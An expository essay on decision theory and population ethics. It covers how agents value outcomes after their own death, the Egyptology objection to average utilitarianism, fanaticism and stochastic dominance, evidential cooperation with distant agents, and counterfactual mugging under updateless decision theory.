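Ordinary reinforcement learning has this problem whenever a task can end early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes agents that learn a reward function from demonstrations. Because the final state has an implicit reward of 0, these agents tend to put off finishing a task when rewards are positive and to end it as soon as possible when rewards are negative. One remedy is to learn a reward for the final state too. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) discusses rewards inferred from people's comparisons between short pieces of behaviour. Adding a constant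 to the reward may change which policy is best without changing how well the reward fits the comparisons. Including the time after a task ends, with its reward fixed at 0, determines the constant. But this assumes that people put no value on that time, which may be wrong if finishing one task frees the agent for another.

### Scoring a life that has ended

Different deaths can have different values. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to utility functions that score whole histories, including finite ones that end in death. A designer could then give 80 to a history that ends with the bodyguard blocking the bullets and 10 to one that ends at the window. Like the averaged utility function in the example with Left and Right, these scores depend on the agent's current beliefs.

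Wyeth and Hutter also question whether missing probability means death. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still allows that interpretation, but they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. It might only show that some programs have stopped making predictions. On this view, the agent does not know what comes next, and one cautious rule is to assume the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this rule gives the same answer as assuming death. In the environment above, the lowest reward is 1. Assuming that an interrupted history continues with rewards of 1 raises the perilous policy's value from 2/3 to 4/3, which is higher than the safe policy's value. If its designers treated missing probability as ignorance rather than death, the agent would therefore take a 50% risk in each round.

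An agent cannot determine from experience whether its surroundings are deadly. Suppose it begins by thinking it equally likely that they are safe or that they kill it with a probability of 10% per step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of only about 11%. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the path it follows, even if the danger is real, because it can never observe its own death. It may keep believing in dangers that it avoids, since an agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

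### Making a will

Somebody who makes a will also chooses between outcomes that follow her last observation. Suppose a woman wants to leave her house to her daughter. Without a will, it would go to a husband who left 30 years ago and never divorced her. A lawyer charges 500 dollars to draw one up. If everything after her death had the same value to her, she would have no reason to pay for the will.

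She can't check that the will works, but she has seen other people inherit houses, which is good evidence that wills work. She may also have learned from others how much to care about a world without her. Kosoy speculates that people who give their lives for their families or for a greater good are following such advice from society. She adds that the model would not explain a sacrifice by humanity as a whole, because humanity would have nobody left to advise it.

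The woman may be paying partly for peace of mind, which she will enjoy while she is alive. But suppose she finds a mistake in the will that would send the house to her husband after all. The lawyer can correct the mistake for 100 dollars or make her forget it for 50. Either would restore her peace of mind, but only the correction would get her daughter the house.

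## Past populations and fixed facts that change how options compare

The colony ship, the burnt painting and the bodyguard's sacrifice all involve effects that an agent can bring about but never see. By contrast, nobody today can affect the welfare of the ancient Egyptians, meaning how good their lives were for them. If utility is additive, their welfare also makes no difference to how our options compare, but several well-known views about the value of populations are not additive.

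Average utilitarianism, in its usual form, ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, objected that whether to have a child would then depend partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were, and he found it hard to see why this should be relevant. Parfit later made the same point with ancient Egyptians. According to *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, his example is now the standard one, and philosophers call the problem the Egyptology objection.

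### Two policies and a thousand past people

Suppose a government must choose between two options. Option A creates 10 people with a welfare of 50 each, and option B creates 100 people with a welfare of 45 each. The only other people who ever live are 1,000 past people with a welfare of 10 each.

| | Average without the past | Average with the past | Total without the past | Total with the past |
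|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 50 | 10.4 | 500 | 10,500 |
| Option B | 45 | 13.2 | 4,500 | 14,500 |

An average utilitarian who leaves out past people chooses A. If past people are counted, the average starts low and both options raise it, but B raises it more because it adds ten times as many people, so the average utilitarian chooses B. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, prefers B either way because its total is 4,000 higher.

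Two past people at a welfare of 10 are enough to reverse the ranking, giving averages of 43.3 for A and 44.3 for B. The ranking also depends on how well the past people lived. If the thousand past people had a welfare of 48 instead of 10, each person in option B would pull the average down, and A would have the higher average, 48.0 to 47.7.

The constant-shift proof doesn't apply here, even though neither option changes the past. The denominator of an average is the number of past and new people combined, so the average can't be split into one term for the past and another for the policy.

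### Leaving the past out of the average

An average utilitarian could leave past people out of the average. McMahan considered a version of the view that counts only living people with known welfare and any people the choice would add. He remarked that this restriction seems admissible because nobody can affect past people, which is the same argument used for ignoring any difference that no action can affect.

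He then gave an example where the restriction changes which option is better. There are 10,000 living people with a welfare of 1, and the choice is between adding 100,000 people at 5 and adding 1,000 people at 50. If only living and new people count, average welfare is 4.64 with the larger group and 5.45 with the smaller, so adding the smaller group is better. If a million past people with a welfare of 1 also count, the averages are 1.36 and 1.05, so adding the larger group is better. An average utilitarian who ignores past people is therefore changing their view about value, rather than just simplifying it.

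The restriction can also create conflict between people with the same values. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) describe two planners who each average over the people in their own future.

- The earlier planner creates either one person at 0, who will be dead before the later planner's choice takes effect, or one person at −1, who will live after it.
- The later planner creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

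If the earlier planner creates the person at 0, the later planner ignores that person and picks the one person at 6 over the three at 5, because the average is higher. The earlier planner counts both people and gets an average of 3. If the earlier planner creates the person at −1 instead, the later planner has to count that person and picks the three at 5, for an average of 3.5. The earlier planner therefore chooses the worse life. Both planners would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which averages 3.75 for the earlier planner and 5 for the later one. They would have reached that outcome if both had counted everyone who ever lives.

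*Sum of Averages* proposes a different repair, which is to take a separate average for the people born at each time and add up the averages. The ancient Egyptians then contribute a fixed amount to the sum, so they are decision-idle for anyone alive today, though they were not for their contemporaries. A woman in ancient Mesoamerica deciding whether to have a child would have needed to know how well off people were in Egypt, a place she could neither reach nor hear about.

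### The case for separability

*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* recommends full separability as the simplest way to avoid all such objections. Let X and Y be two populations that a choice might produce, and let Z be a background population that exists either way. A view is separable if, for all populations,

X + Z is better than Y + Z exactly when X is better than Y

Here the plus sign means combining two populations. Total utilitarianism satisfies this condition. Wilkinson reports in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that if only welfare matters, separability and a few other basic assumptions imply that value is additive.

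The main argument for separability is that violations of it look absurd. Hardly anyone thinks that whether a couple should have a baby depends on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. But additive views have implications that many people find just as hard to accept. Total utilitarianism implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. Critical-level utilitarianism avoids this by subtracting a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding. If the level is 10, a new life at 9 makes the world slightly worse, so for any population of people in misery, a large enough population of people at 9 is worse.

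Equality gives another reason to reject separability. Whether a new person with a welfare of 45 makes a society more unequal depends on how everyone else is doing. McMahan allowed that comparing a child with its contemporaries might matter for this reason, but thought that inequality between people alive now and people in the remote past hardly seems to matter. Someone could therefore reject separability among people who share a society and still treat the Egyptians as a separate term.

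Average utilitarians cannot reject separability just to avoid the unwelcome conclusions of additive views, because their own view has similar ones once there is a background population. With 1,000 past people at welfare level 10, adding one person in misery at −5 lowers the average by 0.015, while adding 100 people at 9 lowers it by 0.091. An average utilitarian must therefore prefer adding the person in misery. Tarsney and Thomas find such results nearly as counterintuitive as those of additive views.

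None of this makes average utilitarianism inconsistent. Someone who accepts it, or Chappell's holism about value, can reply that the past matters to what we should add to it. On this view, deleting the Egyptians from the utility function leads to the wrong choice.

### How a very large past simplifies the choice

Tarsney and Thomas proved that average utilitarianism behaves more and more like an additive view as the background population grows. If the background has an average welfare of c, then adding a population X changes the overall average by

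Σ (w − c) / (number of people in X + number in the background)

where the sum runs over the welfare w of each person in X. When the background is much larger than any population the choice could add, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so only the sum on top matters. That sum is the value that critical-level utilitarianism gives to X, with c as the critical level.

In the policy example, the background's average welfare, c, is 10, so option A scores 10 × 40 = 400 and option B scores 100 × 35 = 3,500. With a very large background, B is better whenever c is below about 44.4. An average utilitarian then needs to know almost nothing about the past except its average welfare. With such a background, some egalitarian views also add up a value for each new life, but that value depends on the whole distribution of welfare in the background.

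The real background population is very large if animals count. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. This gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ people alive today. They suspect that the average welfare of such a population is close to zero and may be slightly negative. If most of the background population consists of advanced alien civilisations instead, they think its average welfare could be almost anything.

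They also calculated how much the background affects the importance of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose 10¹⁰ people are alive with an average welfare of 1, and there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future people from living at a welfare of 2. The background has an average welfare of 0. From their figures, we can calculate how much average welfare the living should give up to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in 100 million.

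| Size of the background | Sacrifice under average utilitarianism | Sacrifice under total utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00000002 | 0.2 |
| 10¹³ | 0.00004 | 0.2 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the largest background population, an average utilitarian should accept losing a fifth of the living generation's welfare. Leaving that population out of the calculation would reduce the acceptable loss by a factor of ten million, even though no action can affect anyone in it.

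This dependence gives other people a way to manipulate average utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of small animals with welfare close to zero and send proof to the Milky Way, whose inhabitants then have to act almost exactly as total utilitarians would. Anyone with a separable view is immune to this trick, but Tarsney and Thomas don't regard this vulnerability as a weighty objection, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way.

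### Uncertainty about the background

A total utilitarian who maximises expected value can ignore the Egyptians, at least if the expected total is finite. Some philosophers reject that rule because it lets a tiny probability of an enormous gain outweigh any certain good. A less demanding rule, stochastic dominance, rules out an option only if another is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) showed that under this rule, uncertainty about background value, which the choice cannot affect, can settle the choice even when that value is simply added to the total.

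Suppose a guarantee is worth 1, while a gamble has a 10% chance of being worth 20 and is otherwise worth 0. Neither dominates, because the guarantee is more likely to reach 1 and the gamble is more likely to reach 20. Now add the value of the rest of the world, which is independent of the choice and very uncertain. In the table below, this added value is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance that it exceeds a given positive level halves each time that level rises by about 35 units.

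| Level of total value | Chance of reaching it with the guarantee | Chance of reaching it with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| 0 | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 34.2% | 35.2% |
| 100 | 6.9% | 7.1% |

The gamble is now more likely than the guarantee to reach any given level, including those between the rows. The guarantee helps reach a level only if the rest of the world falls short of it by 1 or less. The gamble has a 10% chance of helping if the shortfall is 20 or less. Because the background is so uncertain, a shortfall of up to 20 is roughly 20 times as likely as a shortfall of up to 1, so even with only a 10% chance of paying off, the gamble is about twice as likely as the guarantee to help.

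This doesn't contradict the constant-shift proof, which is about expected utility. An agent that maximises expected value would take the gamble with or without the background, since the gamble is worth 2 on average. The background matters to an agent that has no other reason to prefer the gamble.

A risk-averse agent that maximises expected utility may also need to know how much the rest of the world is worth. Suppose its utility is the square root of total value. If the rest of the world is worth 0, the guarantee has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble only 0.45. If the rest of the world is worth 100, the guarantee has 10.05 and the gamble 10.10, so the agent should switch to the gamble. The proof doesn't cover this case because it needs utility to be additive, and here only value is.

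Wilkinson uses Tarsney's result to defend fanaticism, the thesis that for any certain good and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of some large enough finite good is better. Suppose you reject fanaticism and would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives. If you are uncertain enough about how much value there was in ancient Egypt, a gamble on enough lives will stochastically dominate the certain rescue once you count Egypt's value in the total for each option. You then have to either reject stochastic dominance or let your uncertainty about Egypt decide whether to save the one life.

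Earlier arguments of this kind relied on a version of separability that covers every risky option and every uncertain background. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, showed that this version conflicts with stochastic dominance. Wilkinson illustrates this with the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. One option pays out the game if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A second option does the reverse, and the two are equally good.

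Now suppose that the distant background also yields the same game's payout on heads and nothing on tails. The first option then gives a total of zero half of the time and double the game's payout otherwise, while the second always gives the payout of a single game. Both options have the same chances of a total of 4, 8, 16 and so on, but with the remaining probability of one half, the first gives zero and the second gives 2. The second option is therefore better, even though the background is the same for both.

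The constant-shift proof gives no protection here, because it needs a finite average and the average payout of a St Petersburg game is infinite.

Wilkinson responds by requiring separability only when the background is independent of the options. In that case, whatever the background is, the agent faces the same two options, each shifted by the same constant. This weaker principle avoids Russell's conflict and still supports the argument for fanaticism. But together with stochastic dominance, it implies nearly all the verdicts of expected value theory, so anyone who thinks moral caution about risk is reasonable has to reject it. Russell does not know whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that all the consistent views are very strange.

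### A fixed fact about pain

A fact that no action can affect can also matter to someone who adds up welfare and maximises its expected value. Suppose a vet is about to operate on a crab. The vet can't change whether crabs are able to feel pain. If they are, surgery without an anaesthetic causes pain worth −10. The anaesthetic prevents all of that pain but has other effects worth −2.

| | If crabs feel pain | If they do not | Expected value at a probability of 0.3 | Expected value at a probability of 0.1 |
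|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetic | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| No anaesthetic | −10 | 0 | −3 | −1 |

The vet should use the anaesthetic if her probability is 0.3 but not if it is 0.1, and the two options are equally good at 0.2. She may never find out whether she was right, but evidence about crabs' nervous systems can still move her probability across 0.2.

Separability between lives doesn't let her ignore whether crabs feel pain. The crab's welfare is a separate term in the total, but the answer determines how large that term is, so it multiplies the effect of her choice instead of adding to it.

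A fixed fact is purely additive if the gap in utility between any two options is the same whatever the fact turns out to be. The fact then adds the same amount to every option, and an agent that maximises expected utility can leave it out of its utility function. Under total utilitarianism, the gap between the two population policies is 4,000 however the Egyptians lived, but under average utilitarianism it can change sign depending on how they lived. The gap also changes sign for the vet, since the anaesthetic is better by 8 if crabs feel pain and worse by 2 if they do not.

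Suppose she also learns that surgeons operated on 1,000 crabs without anaesthetic a century ago. If crabs feel pain, those operations caused a loss of 10,000. At a probability of 0.3, that possible loss lowers the expected value of each of her options by 3,000, to −3,002 with the anaesthetic and −3,003 without it. She can leave the earlier crabs out of her decision, but she still has to consider whether crabs feel pain.

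## Cooperating with distant agents who reason alike

Even a purely additive fact can affect a choice if the choice is evidence about it. Causal decision theory disregards such evidence, but evidential decision theory counts it. It scores an act a as

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

where P(s | a) is the probability of state s given that the agent chooses a. The act may be a sign of something that it does not cause, such as what a similar person has decided.

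### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player starts with 1 and can cooperate by giving up that 1 so that the other player receives 2.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory recommends it. But suppose the other player reasons so similarly that the two make the same choice 90% of the time. Cooperating then has an evidential score of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, while defecting has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends cooperating, as it does whenever the chance of a match is above 75%.

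In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) starts from a 20-player game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Each player can either cooperate, giving every other player $2, or defect, keeping $5. Each gets $5 if all defect and $38 if all cooperate. Hofstadter used the word "superrationality" for cooperating because similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion. He denied that this involves any strange kind of causation, and compared it to schoolchildren working out 507 divided by 13, who all get the same answer if they do it correctly.

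Causal decision theory can also recommend committing to cooperate if the copying has not happened yet. A player who knows that somebody will copy her tonight has a causal reason to commit now to cooperating tomorrow, because the copies will inherit the commitment. Oesterheld points out that this reason does not apply to agents who already exist far away, since nothing she does now can affect them.

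### Why the constant-shift proof fails

In the dilemma above, the other player's choice adds 2 or 0 to the payoff, whichever act the first player picks. It is therefore a separate term g(s), just as the constant-shift proof requires. Under evidential decision theory, adding that term gives

Σ P(s | a) · [u(a, s) + g(s)] = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s) + Σ P(s | a) · g(s)

The last sum now contains *a*. Against the near-copy, it is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if the player cooperates and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 if she defects. The difference of 1.6 is larger than the 1 she gives up by cooperating.

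The proof still holds under evidential decision theory when P(s | a) is the same for every act. If P(s | a) differs even slightly between acts, a large enough g can change the ranking.

### A trade with someone out of reach

Suppose a woman wants less suffering everywhere, and an artist far beyond her cosmological horizon wants more art everywhere. Neither can affect or observe the other, but they reason alike about decisions of this kind. The woman can give up 2 units of what she values to fund art in her region. The artist can reduce suffering in her own region, which the woman values at 5 units. The woman thinks the probability that the artist will do this is 0.9 if she herself funds art and 0.2 if she does not.

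Let q be the probability she gives to the artist's help before taking her own choice as evidence.

| | Evidential score | Causal score | Either theory, with the distant region deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 5q − 2 | −2 |
| Refuse | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 5q | 0 |

An evidential decision theorist trades, while a causal decision theorist refuses because refusing is better by 2 whatever q is. Someone who has deleted the distant region from her utility function also refuses, whichever theory she follows, because her utility doesn't depend on whether the artist has helped.

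None of this can influence the woman's choice unless she already cares about distant suffering. The correlation gives her evidence about what happens there, but it doesn't give her a reason to care. Oesterheld lists caring about other regions as a precondition and doubts that everyone meets it, since most people in rich countries would save a child from a nearby pond but give little to charities working far away. He also imagines the Namuhs, a species that thinks carefully about cooperation but cares only about Namuhs, who could not exist under our laws of physics. We could do nothing for them, even if they reasoned much as we do.

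The deletion therefore matters to an evidential decision theorist who would otherwise care about the region. It leaves her 1.5 units worse off by her own standards.

### Who takes part

Oesterheld applies this reasoning to a universe, or a set of universes, large enough to contain very many agents who think as we do. Later writers call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. It requires agents who make decisions alike but want different things, since agents with identical goals have nothing to trade. Oesterheld argues that such agents should exist because the same decision method can serve almost any goal.

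Agents can cooperate without helping each other directly. Suppose the woman can help the artist, the artist can help only a third agent, and the third agent can help the woman. If all three reason alike, the woman's decision to help is still evidence that she will receive help. But helping someone who does not reason this way provides no such evidence.

A participant also cannot make an exception for herself. Oesterheld imagines a player named Dennis who adopts the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The others have no reason to adopt a rule that favours Dennis. If they reason as he does, they will each make an exception for themselves, and everybody will defect.

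Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turns the idea into a formal model. Each agent has a type, which represents its values and circumstances, and is uncertain about the types of the others. Utility is a sum of contributions from each agent, so the model leaves out average utilitarians. When there are very many agents, a compromise benefits type t if

Σ p(t′ | t) · (gain from each agent of type t′) ≥ p(t | t) · (loss from each agent of type t)

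Here p(t′ | t) is the probability an agent of type t assigns to another agent being of type t′, and the sum runs over all types except t.

The example with one artist left out a loss. If the woman's choice is evidence about everyone who reasons as she does, that includes agents who share her values. When they fund art too, she loses 2 units for each of them, because she also cares about suffering in their regions. Suppose that a fraction p of all the agents who reason as she does want art and the rest want less suffering. She gains from a general policy of trading only if 5p > 2(1 − p), so p must be above about 29%. If she thinks that only a quarter of them want art, she should refuse, even though she accepts evidential decision theory and cares about every region.

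Treutlein's model uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Roughly, a dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs about everyone's actions under which each agent does best by its own values, treating its own action as evidence about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is an example. Treutlein proved that if the agents' actions are independent, every dependency equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium of game theory. Since the utilities are sums, each agent in an equilibrium without the correlation pursues its own values in its own region.

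### Dividing the gains

Agents who cannot communicate still have to settle on the same compromise. Oesterheld argues that each should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions, without favouring its own, because otherwise some mutually beneficial trades would not happen. Treutlein agrees that efficiency requires a common weighted sum, but objects to choosing the weights by rescaling each utility function to a standard size, because some agents might then do worse than with no compromise.

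One of Treutlein's examples shows the problem. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goals gives her 1 unit of utility. Spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns, and if Alice spends x on them and Bob spends y, his utility is √(2x) + √(2y). The table compares two possible compromises with what happens if each acts alone.

| | Alice spends on Bob's goals | Bob spends on his own goals | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
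|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Both maximise the sum with equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 | 2 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.85 | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 |

Giving Alice's and Bob's utilities equal weight leaves Bob worse off than if he had acted alone. The Nash bargaining solution picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains, so both gain. It amounts to giving Bob's utility about 1.92 times the weight of Alice's. Treutlein suggests that distant agents might converge on this solution because a few plausible axioms support it.

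However, the answer depends on what would happen without a deal, and Treutlein leaves open how to define that for agents who never negotiate. A smaller group might also do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating among themselves. In some cases, this is true of every compromise that improves on everyone's acting alone.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

An altruist who thinks causal decision theory is probably right may still have reason to trade. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue for this with a version of Newcomb's problem, the best-known case in which causal and evidential decision theory disagree. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B contains either ten doses or none. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put ten doses in box B only if she predicted that the agent would take box B alone.

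Taking only box B has an evidential score of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and taking both boxes has a score of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, so taking only box B leads by 8.8. Under causal decision theory, taking both is better by one life because the doses are already in place. If the agent gives evidential decision theory a probability of only 1% and weights each theory's margin by that theory's probability, taking both wins by 0.99 to 0.088.

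Suppose that other people face similar choices and reason in a similar way, and that the agent taking only box B is evidence that each of them is 1% more likely to do the same. With 1,025 such people, the evidential stakes are 1 + 0.01 × 1,025 = 11.25 times as large, and 0.088 × 11.25 = 0.99, so the two theories carry about equal weight. With more people, the balance favours taking only box B. The causal stakes stay at one life because the agent does not cause anybody else's choice.

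The same reasoning applies to the trade with the artist. Trading is better by 1.5 under evidential decision theory, and refusing is better by 2 under causal decision theory, so the woman should trade if she gives the evidential theory a probability above 57%. If there are 100 artists in the same position, and each one's help would be worth 5 to her, the advantage of trading under the evidential theory grows to 100 × 3.5 − 2 = 348, and the threshold falls to about 0.6%. This argument doesn't apply to someone who has deleted distant regions from her utility function, since she should refuse under both theories.

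The wager assumes that people should hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues support this with two cases in which hedging explains people's intuitions. In the first, the agent can take an extra box containing a stick of gum, but taking it is evidence that a million doses are missing from the other box. Leaving the gum seems sensible even to many who favour causal decision theory. In the second, the extra box contains a million doses, and taking it is evidence about little more than the gum, so taking both boxes seems sensible.

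But hedging between decision theories requires a rule for combining them. One can also be uncertain about that rule, and about the rule for resolving that uncertainty, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that some solution exists. Someone who rejects hedging can accept all their arithmetic and still follow the decision theory she finds most likely to be correct.

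### Knowing one's own reasons

A long-standing objection to evidential decision theory is that it mistakes symptoms for causes. Oesterheld discusses an example from Yudkowsky in which people who chew gum are far more likely to die of throat abscesses, because a gene causes both the abscesses and the chewing. But gum protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend giving up gum anyway, because chewing it is evidence of having the gene.

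The usual reply is that the bad news disappears once the agent knows why she is choosing. If the gene works by producing a craving, she can notice whether she has the craving. If she then decides by studying the death rates, her decision gives her no further evidence about the gene. Oesterheld compares this to wet grass, which is no longer evidence of rain once you know the sprinkler was on.

This reply also seems to weaken the case for cooperating. If the woman knows her reasons for trading, she might learn nothing more about the artist from her own choice. But the artist is deciding for the same reasons, so when the woman finds out where those reasons lead, she learns about the artist too. Her choice would give her no new evidence only if she already knew where the reasons led, and then she would have nothing left to decide.

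The reply does narrow the group, because an act done only for a particular reason gives no evidence about agents who are unmoved by that reason. If the woman trades because of an argument about correlated decisions, she gets evidence about others who find such arguments convincing, but not about the many who have never heard of them or would dismiss them.

Direct news about the others can also destroy the correlation. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting players' replies tells one of the 20 players that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her choice now gives her almost no evidence about theirs, so she should defect, which pays $7 instead of $2. If every player hears such a prediction, they all have reason to defect. A player who had settled on a policy before hearing the news could avoid this. The woman and the artist don't have this problem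 because no news can cross the horizon, so their trade works partly because they can't observe its result.

Experiments with human players fit this pattern. Oesterheld cites results in which 97% of people defected when told the other player had defected, 84% when told the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they did not know. Under causal reasoning, a player should defect in all three situations. The usual explanation is that people are irrational, so the results only weakly support the view that people treat their own choices as evidence.

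### Doubts about the size of the correlation

The trade depends on the gap between 0.9 and 0.2, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate it. Treutlein sets aside how to tell whether two agents' decisions are dependent. He also notes that predicting a similar agent is circular, because the woman has to work out what it would conclude while it is trying to work out the same about her. She therefore cannot work out the probabilities before she chooses.

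Recent papers differ on what similarity between agents implies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that include themselves in the world they predict. Such an agent expects an exact copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends defecting in a dilemma between two similar but self-interested agents, Alice and Sue, neither of whom knows much about how the other makes decisions. The woman and the artist are closer to Alice and Sue than to exact copies, so a defender of the trade has to explain why general similarity is enough.

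In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told language models how similar the other player's reasoning was to their own. At a stated similarity of 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes cooperated, calculating an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. At other times it argued that both players would see that defecting was better, and defected. It could reach that second conclusion even at 100%. The same model can therefore reach opposite answers to the same problem, which suggests that similar reasoning may produce a weaker correlation than the figures of 0.9 and 0.2 imply.

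Oesterheld replies that a weak correlation is enough if there are many agents. If 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us, but a billion others do, and our cooperating raises each one's chance of cooperating by one percentage point, we should expect ten million more to cooperate. This answers the worry that the woman's own sacrifice of 2 would outweigh the evidence. But enough of those agents must still want art, because if too few do, a larger population only multiplies the expected loss.

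Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld thinks they are rare, and notes that agents cannot all be opposites of one another. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. MacAskill and colleagues add that if opposites outnumbered the agents who act as we do, the evidence would still matter, but it would favour the other option. Distant agents would be irrelevant only if the two groups were almost exactly balanced.

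### Unknown values

Even a strong correlation is of little use if the woman does not know what distant agents want. For example, she might fund art for beings who care only about mathematics. If she is likely to guess wrong about them, similar agents are presumably likely to do the same about her. Let v be the probability that a distant agent who tries to help her produces what she values. The evidential gain from trading is then 3.5v, which exceeds her loss of 2 only if v is above 57%.

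Oesterheld thinks we can make educated guesses about these values by studying how evolution and culture shape what beings care about. He also argues that being ignorant of them does not automatically justify favouring one's own values. People on Earth differ widely in what they value, and the woman has no special reason to think her concern for suffering is more common elsewhere than the artist's concern for art. Some actions might help even without a detailed guess, such as making sure that more capable successors will be willing to cooperate once they have learned more.

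That reply gives the woman a stronger reason not to assume everyone shares her goals than to give up 2 units for art today. With v at 0.4, she should decline this trade. She should still keep distant suffering in her utility function, because a better guess about what the artist wants, and about what the artist would guess in turn, could make the next trade worthwhile.

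## Paying for a possibility already ruled out

The woman who trades with an artist beyond the horizon believes the artist probably exists. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a stranger bargain, in which someone must decide whether to pay for the sake of an event she knows did not happen.

Omega, a being that reliably predicts people's decisions and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks a woman for 100 dollars. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives her 10,000 dollars, but only if Omega predicts that she would have paid after tails. She first hears about the deal after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks her for the money.

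| | Result after heads | Result after tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Policy of refusing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nesov removes the easy reasons for paying. Omega will never come back, so she gains nothing from a reputation for keeping such bargains. He also assumes the coin was bound to land tails, so even if physics splits the world into many branches, practically none of them contains a version of her who collects 10,000 dollars.

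The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that she should keep her money under both causal and evidential decision theory. She has seen tails, so heads has a probability of zero whatever she does, and paying is not even evidence of anything good. An agent that follows either theory can ignore everything that would have followed heads without changing this choice.

The deletion does matter if she judges the two policies as they looked before the toss. Suppose her utility function gives 0 to every outcome after heads. The policy of paying then scores 0.5 × (−100) = −50 and the policy of refusing scores 0, so she refuses. The constant-shift proof doesn't apply, because she deletes 10,000 under the policy of paying and 0 under the policy of refusing.

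### Updateless decision theory

Five months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described what later became known as updateless decision theory, which recommends paying.

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a computer program that takes in all its memories and sensory data and returns an output. If the program returns "pay" when it sees tails, then any other process that works out what the program does, including Omega's prediction, will also arrive at "pay". The output therefore logically determines what Omega would predict after heads, even though it has no causal influence on the coin or the past.

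The agent starts with a list of possible worlds and preferences about how each turns out. After seeing tails, an ordinary agent sets the probability of every heads world to zero and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. Dai's agent skips this step. It ignores a world only if it never receives its current input there and nothing there depends logically on its output. A heads world fails the second condition, because Omega's payment there depends on what the agent does after tails.

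Dai's original algorithm chose a response to one input at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version that chooses a whole policy f by calculating

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here E is one way the possible worlds might turn out, M(f, E) is its probability if the agent follows f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent does this calculation before any input arrives and then follows the best policy, whatever it sees.

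Such an agent can still respond to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. The agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gives to the colour that appears. The best policy is to answer 5/10 at first and 4/9 if the first ball is red, the same answers that ordinary updating gives.

The two methods agree whenever the result after each observation depends only on the act chosen after that observation. A policy is then worth

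Σ P(o) · E[u(a, s) | o]

where o is an observation and a is the act that the policy prescribes for it. Each act appears in only one term, so the agent can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each observation separately. In the mugging, the act chosen after tails also appears in the term for heads, so this shortcut fails.

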